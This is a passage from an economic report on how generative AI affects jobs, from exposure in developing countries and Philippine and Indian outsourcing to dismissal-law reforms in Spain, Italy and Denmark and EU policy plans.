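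Suppose a data-entry clerk has four tasks that score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is high and the scores hardly vary, so AI could do nearly the whole job. A shop assistant might score 0.8 for stock records, 0.5 for answering questions, 0.2 for serving at the till and 0.1 for filling shelves. AI could take over the records, but the shop would still need the assistant. Worldwide, about 8% of employment is in occupations more like the clerk's and 17% in occupations more like the shop assistant's.

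Graduates, young people and women are more likely than other workers to hold jobs that AI could replace. In upper-middle-income countries, 10% of working women hold such a job, compared with 6% of working men. The share is 10.4% among workers aged 16 to 35 and 4.3% among those aged 56 to 65. In low-income countries, fewer than 3% of all workers hold such a job, but 13.2% of graduates do. Exposure to AI also rises with household income. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have jobs with some exposure, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth.

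Clerical work helped bring women into paid jobs in today's rich countries. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that poorer countries could lose this route before many women have used it. They compare the risk to premature deindustrialisation, in which factory jobs stop growing while a country is still poor.

The researchers also found that workers in poorer countries do less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich ones, so standard exposure scores probably exaggerate what AI can do there. But the surveys behind this finding date from 2012 to 2016 and, in the poorer countries, cover only towns. The researchers had to estimate workers' tasks from computer use at work, so the finding may partly reflect how few office workers in those countries had computers a decade ago.

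### Jobs that AI could assist but doesn't reach

Workers need internet access to benefit from AI. In Mali, 12% of jobs have some exposure to AI, but only one in ten of the people who hold them has internet access, so 1.2% of all workers are both exposed and online. In Guinea-Bissau, 4.3% of shop assistants have internet access, compared with nearly all in Poland.

Workers in jobs that AI could replace are much more likely to be online than workers in jobs it could help. In low-income countries, 72% of graduates in the replaceable jobs are already online. AI could therefore replace a bank clerk in Bamako well before it helps a shop assistant there.

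Gmyrek and colleagues count 442 million jobs in 49 countries that AI could assist, and 67 million of the people in them (15%) have no internet access. That probably understates the gap, because good data are missing for many of the poorest countries. Most of the developing-country surveys also ask whether a household has internet, not whether a worker can use it at work.

The gap is much larger under a stricter test, which is whether people use a computer at work. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* finds that AI could make 8% to 14% of the region's jobs more productive, but that poor digital access holds back up to half of them, about 17 million jobs. AI could fully automate only 2% to 5% of the region's jobs. In Mexico and Peru, most people in jobs that AI could assist don't use a computer at work, according to the European Training Foundation's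 *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026). This test may exaggerate the barrier, because a shop assistant can ask a chatbot a question on a phone.

The foundation, an EU agency that works with neighbouring countries, also reports survey results on generative AI use at work in 2024. The share of users was 3% in Serbia and in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 4% in North Macedonia and 20% in Kosovo. It was 5% or lower in Italy, Greece and Portugal, so workers in poorer countries do not always use AI less.

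### When the client automates

Low wages protect some workers from being replaced by software, but they give less protection to people who work for foreign clients. Suppose an American phone company pays a contractor in Manila $1,800 a month for each agent who answers its calls. The agent's pay costs the contractor $600, and offices, night transport, supervision and recruitment cost another $700. An AI system that could do the same work for $1,000 a month would cost more than the agent's pay but less than the phone company pays the contractor.

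The phone company would save $800 a month per agent by switching to AI. Even if the contractor gave up its whole profit and charged $1,300, it would still lose the contract. A Manila bank that employs its own clerk for $800 a month, including overheads, would keep the clerk. The agent and the clerk may have the same skills and pay, but the phone company compares the cost of AI with the contractor's price, while the bank compares it with local costs.

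This route can hurt a city that depends on call centres, but it accounts for a minority of exposed workers even in the Philippines. BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) reports an ILO estimate that 27.2% of Filipino workers, about 12.7 million people, have jobs with some exposure. That is the highest share in Southeast Asia, where the average is 22.9%, according to the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026). The outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million Filipinos, so even if all their jobs were exposed, they would make up only 15% of exposed workers. Most of the others work for local employers or for themselves.

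### Call centres shrink worldwide and grow in the Philippines

Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls between 2009 and the start of this decline. The decline began in high-income countries.

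Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, also compares call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two moved together before ChatGPT's release. Since then, call-centre employment has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing. A general slowdown is an unlikely explanation because it would have affected both. But customers also moved from phone calls to apps in these years, which would have reduced call-centre work even without chatbots.

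People who leave call centres in these countries for another job seldom move up. Half go to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move to technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), software or data jobs, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. These percentages cover only people who found another job, so they don't measure how many others ended up without work or in informal jobs.

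The Philippines seems to contradict the global trend. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in May 2026 that overseas call-centre employment was still rising.

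Both trends can occur if companies combine AI with cheaper labour. Suppose a company has 600 agents in Ohio, who cost $4,500 a month each, and 400 in Manila, who cost $1,800. AI starts to answer 30% of its calls, so it needs 700 agents. It cuts 300 jobs in Ohio and moves another 100 to Manila, leaving 200 agents in Ohio and 500 in Manila.

| | Agents in Ohio | Agents in Manila | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
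| Before AI | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| AI answers 30% of calls | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| AI answers 70% of calls | 0 | 300 | 300 |

In this example, Manila gains jobs until the company has almost none left to move from Ohio, and then Manila loses jobs too. This pattern would explain why the global decline began in rich countries, but nobody has tested whether it explains the growth in the Philippines.

Total employment can also rise while AI reduces hiring. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support staff resolve 15% more issues per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. At that rate, 87 agents can do the work of 100. Employment would hold steady only if clients sent 15% more work.

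Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that the Philippine outsourcing industry's association has cut its forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The lower figure would mean fewer jobs than in 2025. He links the change to automation and to clients who pay for results instead of hours. A contractor paid by the hour earns less if AI shortens calls, but one paid for each problem solved keeps the saving, so it has a reason to employ fewer agents.

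| | Growth in revenue | Growth in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5.3% | 3.6% |

These figures show little sign of an effect from AI up to 2025. Employment growth slowed by 3.8 points between 2023 and 2025, but revenue growth slowed by 4.2 points, so weaker sales could account for the whole change. In the 2026 forecast, by contrast, revenue growth picks up slightly while hiring slows.

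### India's software firms and new labour codes

India sells software work abroad as well as customer service. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to take over tasks that outsourcing staff in both countries used to do.

Large Indian software firms began to shrink before AI could do much of their work. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro together had about 64,000 fewer employees in March 2024 than a year earlier. They had recruited heavily during the pandemic and then hired fewer people than left, so much of the loss fell on graduates who would otherwise have got a first job. The end of the pandemic boom explains the decline better than AI does.

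In July 2025 TCS announced that it would dismiss about 12,000 people, or 2% of its staff. Most were middle and senior managers, whose long service did not protect them. The company's chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason.

Four months later, on 21 November 2025, India replaced 29 labour laws with four codes. Factories, mines and plantations with at least 100 workers had needed government permission to dismiss staff they no longer needed. The new Industrial Relations Code raised that threshold to 300, a change several states had already made, starting with Rajasthan in 2014.

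A factory with 200 workers can now dismiss surplus staff without asking permission if it gives a month's notice and pays 15 days' wages for each year of service. A worker with eight years' service would receive about four months' pay on top of the notice. The employer must also pay 15 days' wages into a retraining fund for each worker it dismisses.

The permission rule never covered software firms or call centres, so the higher threshold makes no difference to most of the jobs that AI can do. It matters more for office clerks in medium-sized factories, whose employers can now cut their posts more easily.

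The codes confirm that employers in any industry, including those with office staff, may use fixed-term contracts. Fixed-term staff get the same pay and benefits as permanent colleagues, and a leaving payment called gratuity after one year instead of five. As in Europe, an employer can let such a contract run out, though a junior software tester who leaves after two years would get roughly a month's pay in gratuity. Firms unsure what AI will soon do therefore have a reason to offer graduates fixed-term contracts, but the codes are too new for anyone to have measured whether firms are doing so.

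### Which local institutions still matter

An American phone company that ends a contract in Manila does not pay the agents' severance, so the firing cost *F* does not enter its decision unless the contractor has negotiated an early termination fee. A contractor that insists on one may lose the business to a competitor in another country. Sharma (2026), in *QA*, reports that Jamaica's outsourcing association is trying to win back 10,000 jobs, and it will have to compete with the Philippines and India for them.

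Philippine law affects how the agents bear the loss. An employer without enough work can put staff on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work, and usually their pay, without dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that TTEC, an American contractor, put at least 1,500 call-centre workers on floating status. Former employees told the labour department that they lost their jobs because the phone company Verizon had ended its contract, and they did not mention AI in their complaint, as reported.

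When floating status ends, the employer has to recall the workers or dismiss them. The Labor Code sets severance at one month's pay per year of service if the employer installs labour-saving technology or no longer needs the post. If the employer cuts jobs to prevent losses, the rate is half a month. Suppose an agent with six years' service earns 25,000 pesos a month:

| | Pay lost on floating status | Severance |
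|---|---|---|
| The contractor installs AI and dismisses her at once | none | 150,000 pesos |
| The client installs AI, and the contractor cuts jobs to prevent losses | up to 150,000 pesos | 75,000 pesos |

An agent replaced by software may be 225,000 pesos worse off if the client bought it than if her employer did. A court could rule that her post was redundant and award the higher severance, but only if she brought a case. Philippine unemployment insurance pays half of insured earnings for up to two months, and only after a dismissal. Unions want a new law for outsourcing workers that would end the use of floating status when a foreign client leaves.

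Local labour law also affects the quality of the jobs that remain. The European Training Foundation cites case studies by Rani and colleagues of software that assigns and monitors work in similar workplaces in four countries. The software improved coordination in Italy and France without much harm to working conditions, but in India and South Africa it brought intrusive monitoring and clearly worse jobs. Weaker labour rules are a likely reason, though a few case studies cannot separate their effect from that of other differences between the countries.

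AI also creates outsourced work that falls outside labour law. More than two million Filipinos label data or do similar online tasks, according to informal government estimates from 2023. Platforms treat them as independent contractors, and many earn less than the minimum wage. A call centre agent who turns to this work after the centre closes would get no notice or severance pay the next time a client leaves.

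American law could matter more to these workers than Philippine law. The Straits Times describes a bill in Congress and proposals from the telecommunications regulator that would discourage companies from sending calls abroad. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) reports that executives in the Philippines fear a difficult period. Clients may postpone expansion before any rule takes effect, which would reduce hiring even if AI had no effect. Restrictions could also stop companies from moving jobs from places like Ohio to Manila, and those moves may be what has kept Philippine employment growing.

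Local politicians have little influence over an American phone company's contracts but much more over town-hall jobs. When a city loses a large call centre, many of the applicants for town-hall jobs will be young graduates who have already had a good job.

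## What happened when countries changed the rules?

A government has little power over a foreign client that automates its call centre, but it can change the rules for employers at home. Spain and Italy have both tried to narrow the gap between permanent and temporary workers, Spain by restricting temporary contracts and Italy by making permanent staff cheaper to dismiss. Both reforms predate the wide use of generative AI.

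### Spain restricts temporary contracts

*The impact of reforms supported by the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2026), a study by CEPS and Ecorys for the European Commission, describes Spain's labour reform of December 2021. Permanent contracts became the default, and employers may now use temporary ones for only two reasons. The reform abolished contracts for a specific job or service, which could last three or four years. It also raised social contributions on contracts shorter than 30 days and increased the fines for abuse.

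For seasonal work, the reform promoted a permanent contract called *fijo-discontinuo*. A hotel receptionist on this contract works and is paid only in season, but the hotel has to recall her the next year. If it doesn't, she can challenge that as a dismissal.

The share of Spanish employees on temporary contracts fell from 26.3% in 2019 to 15–16% in 2024. CEPS and Ecorys found that the reform contributed greatly to this fall, which particularly benefited young people, women and workers born abroad. Fewer people moved from work to unemployment, and young workers stayed in work for longer.

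The effect on the number of jobs is less certain. The study compares Spain with several estimates of how employment would have developed without the reform, and finds an average gain of about 3%. That would have raised GDP by as much as 2%, but some of the gain may have come from the recovery from the pandemic and from high immigration. Without the employment gain, and assuming that permanent workers are 5% more productive than temporary ones, the study estimates that GDP was only 0.3% higher in 2023. The results don't suggest that the reform reduced employment overall, but they are weak evidence that it created many jobs.

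### Do the new permanent jobs last?

Economists at the Madrid research institute Fedea, including José Ignacio Conde-Ruiz, have argued that the reform changed what contracts are called more than how long jobs last. This is possible under Spanish severance rules. The table gives the cost of letting go of a clerk who earns €24,000 a year.

| Time in the job | Temporary contract runs out | Lawful dismissal from a permanent job | Unfair dismissal from a permanent job |
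|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | €390 | €660 | €1,080 |
| 5 years | – | €6,600 | €10,800 |

After six months, ending a permanent contract costs the employer a few hundred euros more than letting a temporary one expire. Ending a permanent contract during its trial period costs nothing. Firing costs protect a clerk with twenty years' service, but they give a new recruit little protection on either type of contract.

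The two sides can also read the same figures differently. Suppose firms used to hire 20 permanent workers, who stayed 40 months on average, and 80 temporary ones, who stayed four. After the reform, 40 of the 80 get permanent contracts and stay eight months. Nobody's job has become shorter and 40 people's jobs last twice as long, yet the average stay of permanent recruits falls from 40 months to about 19, which can be read as a failure. The fair test is how long all new jobs last, and the CEPS and Ecorys findings for young workers favour the reform on that test.

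Spain's job centres do not count seasonal employees as unemployed between seasons, so critics also say the official count makes the reform look more successful than it was. This is a reasonable objection to the job centres' figures, but CEPS and Ecorys used the EU's labour force survey, in which people report whether they are working and looking for work.

If AI replaces a junior clerk in Madrid, her employer must now give a reason for dismissing her and usually pay her compensation. The reform does not help job applicants if she leaves and the employer keeps the post empty.

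### Smaller reforms in Greece and Portugal

In 2021, Greece gave blue-collar workers the same dismissal rules as office staff. CEPS and Ecorys report that this made blue-collar jobs more stable, with no measurable effect on total employment. The reform helped workers who do the kind of work AI threatens least.

In Portugal, a law in force since May 2023 presumes that couriers and drivers who work through apps are employees. How much it helped them depended on how far their case went. Platforms won 53 of 69 cases in courts of first instance, but couriers won 12 of 15 in the appeal courts.

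### Italy makes dismissal cheaper

In 2012 Italy limited the right of workers in firms with more than 15 employees to get their jobs back after an unfair dismissal. The 2015 reform, known as the Jobs Act, went further for anyone hired from 7 March that year. If a larger firm dismissed them unfairly, they would in most cases receive two months' pay per year of service, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 24.

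Existing permanent staff kept the older rules until they changed jobs, so a clerk hired in February 2015 had different protection from a colleague hired that April. The reform left the insiders' position largely intact and made the newest permanent staff the cheapest to dismiss.

Permanent hiring in Italy jumped in 2015, but employers could also claim the three-year contribution exemption that year. Paolo Sestito and Eliana Viviano, economists at the Bank of Italy, used records from the Veneto region to separate the effect of the exemption from that of the new dismissal rules. They could do this because the exemption applied to firms of every size, whereas the dismissal rules mattered mainly for firms with more than 15 employees. They attributed most of the extra permanent hiring to the exemption and a small part to cheaper dismissal.

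Evidence on people who lost their jobs is less favourable. *Employment Protection Works*, a May 2026 paper by the union body TUAC, cites a 2024 study by Marco Francesconi and Daniela Sonedda of the 2012 reform. They found that weaker protection made dismissed workers less likely to be hired again and lowered the wages of those who were, with young and vulnerable workers losing most.

This counts against the idea that cheaper dismissal helps outsiders. In the firing-cost model, lower firing costs should make firms more willing to hire, so people who lose a job should find another more easily. But the reform took effect in a deep recession, when few firms were hiring on any terms, so the same change might do less harm in a growing economy.

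TUAC also cites a 2025 OECD study of the Jobs Act, which found that productivity in the affected firms rose by an average of 1% a year over five years, while workers' share of income fell by up to 0.7%. These figures don't fully support TUAC's conclusion that employers took the gains. If output per worker rose by about 5% and workers' share of it fell by 0.7%, pay per worker would still have risen by roughly 4%. Workers as a group would have gained, though less than their employers, and people who lost their jobs may have gained nothing.

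### What courts and voters did next

Italy's government and courts later reversed much of the 2015 change. In 2018 the government raised the minimum compensation from four to six months' pay and the maximum from 24 to 36. Later that year the Constitutional Court struck down the fixed formula, leaving judges to decide the amount.

Under the 2015 formula, unfairly dismissing a clerk with four years' service who earned €2,000 a month cost the employer €16,000. Since 2018 it has cost between €12,000 and €72,000, depending on the judge. The employer now faces a higher likely cost and more of the uncertainty that the 2015 reform was meant to reduce.

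The court's rulings in 2024 and 2025 strengthened workers' remedies again. In June 2025 unions forced a referendum on repealing the Jobs Act rules, but only about 30% of voters took part, short of the 50% needed for a valid result. The rules therefore survive, though much altered. A firm that bought an AI system in 2016 and dismissed staff in 2019 would have faced quite different costs from those it had planned for.

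### One contract for everyone?

Some economists want to replace temporary and permanent contracts with a single contract that would give every new recruit an open-ended job, with protection that grows the longer they stay. Tito Boeri and Pietro Garibaldi proposed a version for Italy in 2008, and a hundred Spanish economists signed a manifesto for another in 2009.

The main argument for this is that firms would no longer face a sudden jump in firing costs when a temporary contract ends. In the firing-cost model, a worker who cost €30,000 and had a 15% yearly risk of a €45,000 dismissal had to produce at least €36,750 to get a permanent job. If dismissal in the early years cost only €5,000, the minimum would be €30,750. A firm unsure what AI will soon do could then keep far more of its junior staff.

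But the newest staff, many of them young, would be the cheapest to dismiss. They would leave with some severance pay, which is better than having a contract expire, but they would still bear the job losses.

TUAC's paper does not directly discuss the single contract, but TUAC opposes weakening job protection in general, which some versions of the contract would do for permanent staff. Citing the OECD's 2025 *Employment Outlook*, it argues that voluntary job changes raise productivity, while forced ones largely cancel out the gain. It says weaker protection would increase forced moves, with older workers among the worst affected. TUAC also cites OECD evidence that more older people are in work where protection is stronger, although that is a correlation.

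The OECD's economists reply that strict protection discourages hiring, slows the movement of workers to better firms and encourages the use of temporary contracts. Both sides agree that a wide gap in protection between permanent and temporary contracts does harm, but they disagree about how to close it. TUAC wants to restrict temporary contracts. It cites a Dutch study in which tighter rules on temporary work appeared to increase moves into permanent jobs, and notes that the OECD called Spain's reform a step in the right direction.

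Italy's 2015 contract introduced protection that grows with service but left temporary contracts in place. Spain restricted temporary contracts without lowering the cost of dismissing permanent staff. Neither country has therefore tested a single contract that replaces both temporary and permanent ones. So far, Spain's approach has worked better for outsiders.

### Why Denmark is hard to copy

Denmark combines fairly easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and large public programmes to retrain people and find them work, a mix known as flexicurity. Office staff with long service still get up to six months' notice. Members of an unemployment insurance fund can receive up to 90% of their previous pay, subject to a ceiling, for up to two years. Five years after a mass layoff, Danish workers' earnings losses were less than half those of Italians.

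A country can copy the dismissal rules with one law, but it needs tax revenue every year to pay the benefits. Suppose every unemployed person receives 60% of the average wage, and a tax on registered wages funds these benefits. The table shows the tax rate needed if everyone earns the same.

| | 5% unemployment | 10% unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a job is registered | 3.2% | 6.7% |
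| Half of those with jobs are registered | 6.3% | 13.3% |

Informal work doubles the tax on registered jobs, which gives employers another reason not to register people. People who work for cash can also claim unemployment benefits unless an employment service checks, so weak services make the scheme even more expensive. A country with high unemployment and widespread informal work would need the highest tax just when AI was removing registered jobs.

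Employment services also take years to improve. Spain modernised its services alongside its contract reform, and more jobseekers took up training. But CEPS and Ecorys found that the services seemed to reach fewer vulnerable people, such as young people out of work and education, in 2023 than in 2021. France instead cut benefits to push jobseekers into work sooner. They found jobs faster, but not necessarily more stable ones.

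Where parties trade favours for votes, the design of support for workers matters as much as its budget. Politicians can't hand out an automatic benefit as a favour, but a training place that a local official awards at will may become one. In Brazil, secure water supplies reduced requests for favours. Applying this to AI job loss is an inference, but it suggests that such countries should introduce automatic benefits first.

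### What the EU is planning

National governments decide most dismissal law, and the EU's current plans would not change it. The largest is the Quality Jobs Act, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), a consultation with unions and employers ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. It covered five areas:

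- AI and algorithmic management, meaning software that sets shifts, assigns work or monitors staff
- health and safety
- subcontracting
- fair digital and green transitions
- enforcement

The Commission had not published the proposal by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied in Brussels to demand limits on subcontracting, according to the building workers' union federation EFBWW. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reported that the commissioner responsible hoped to adopt it in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, which usually takes years.

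New rules on algorithmic management have the most political support. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) records a vote of 451 to 45 for them, with 153 abstentions. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess the risks of such systems and give workers an independent human review. That could help a clerk whom software has selected for dismissal, but would do little for a clerk whom software has replaced. Training comes closest to what the replaced clerk needs, and the European Trade Union Confederation wants a legal right to it during working hours, according to industriAll Europe.

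*AI’s impact on Europe’s job market* (Pozzi, Kuiper and Valetto, July 2025) proposes an "AI Social Compact" that deals with job loss directly. The compact would link income support, career guidance and retraining to the European Social Fund, and teach people how to use AI as well as skills that AI is less likely to replace. It has no legal status.

One proposal is to build on the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers, which reportedly has €35 million a year. The fund's ceiling was €186 million a year, in 2018 prices, before governments cut it in 2024. At €5,000 per person, €35 million would help 7,000 people a year, while the estimated shortfall in permanent hiring of young people in France alone is about 75,000 a year.

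The fund can support temporary workers whose contracts end as well as dismissed staff, but normally only where at least 200 people lose their jobs. It can't help graduates who were never hired. These graduates are also difficult to count, which is one reason *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) proposes a Commission unit to monitor junior vacancies, AI use by occupation, changes in how firms organise their staff, and workers' share of national income. The paper also proposes that AI companies share usage data with researchers, who otherwise have to rely on what firms say about their own AI use.
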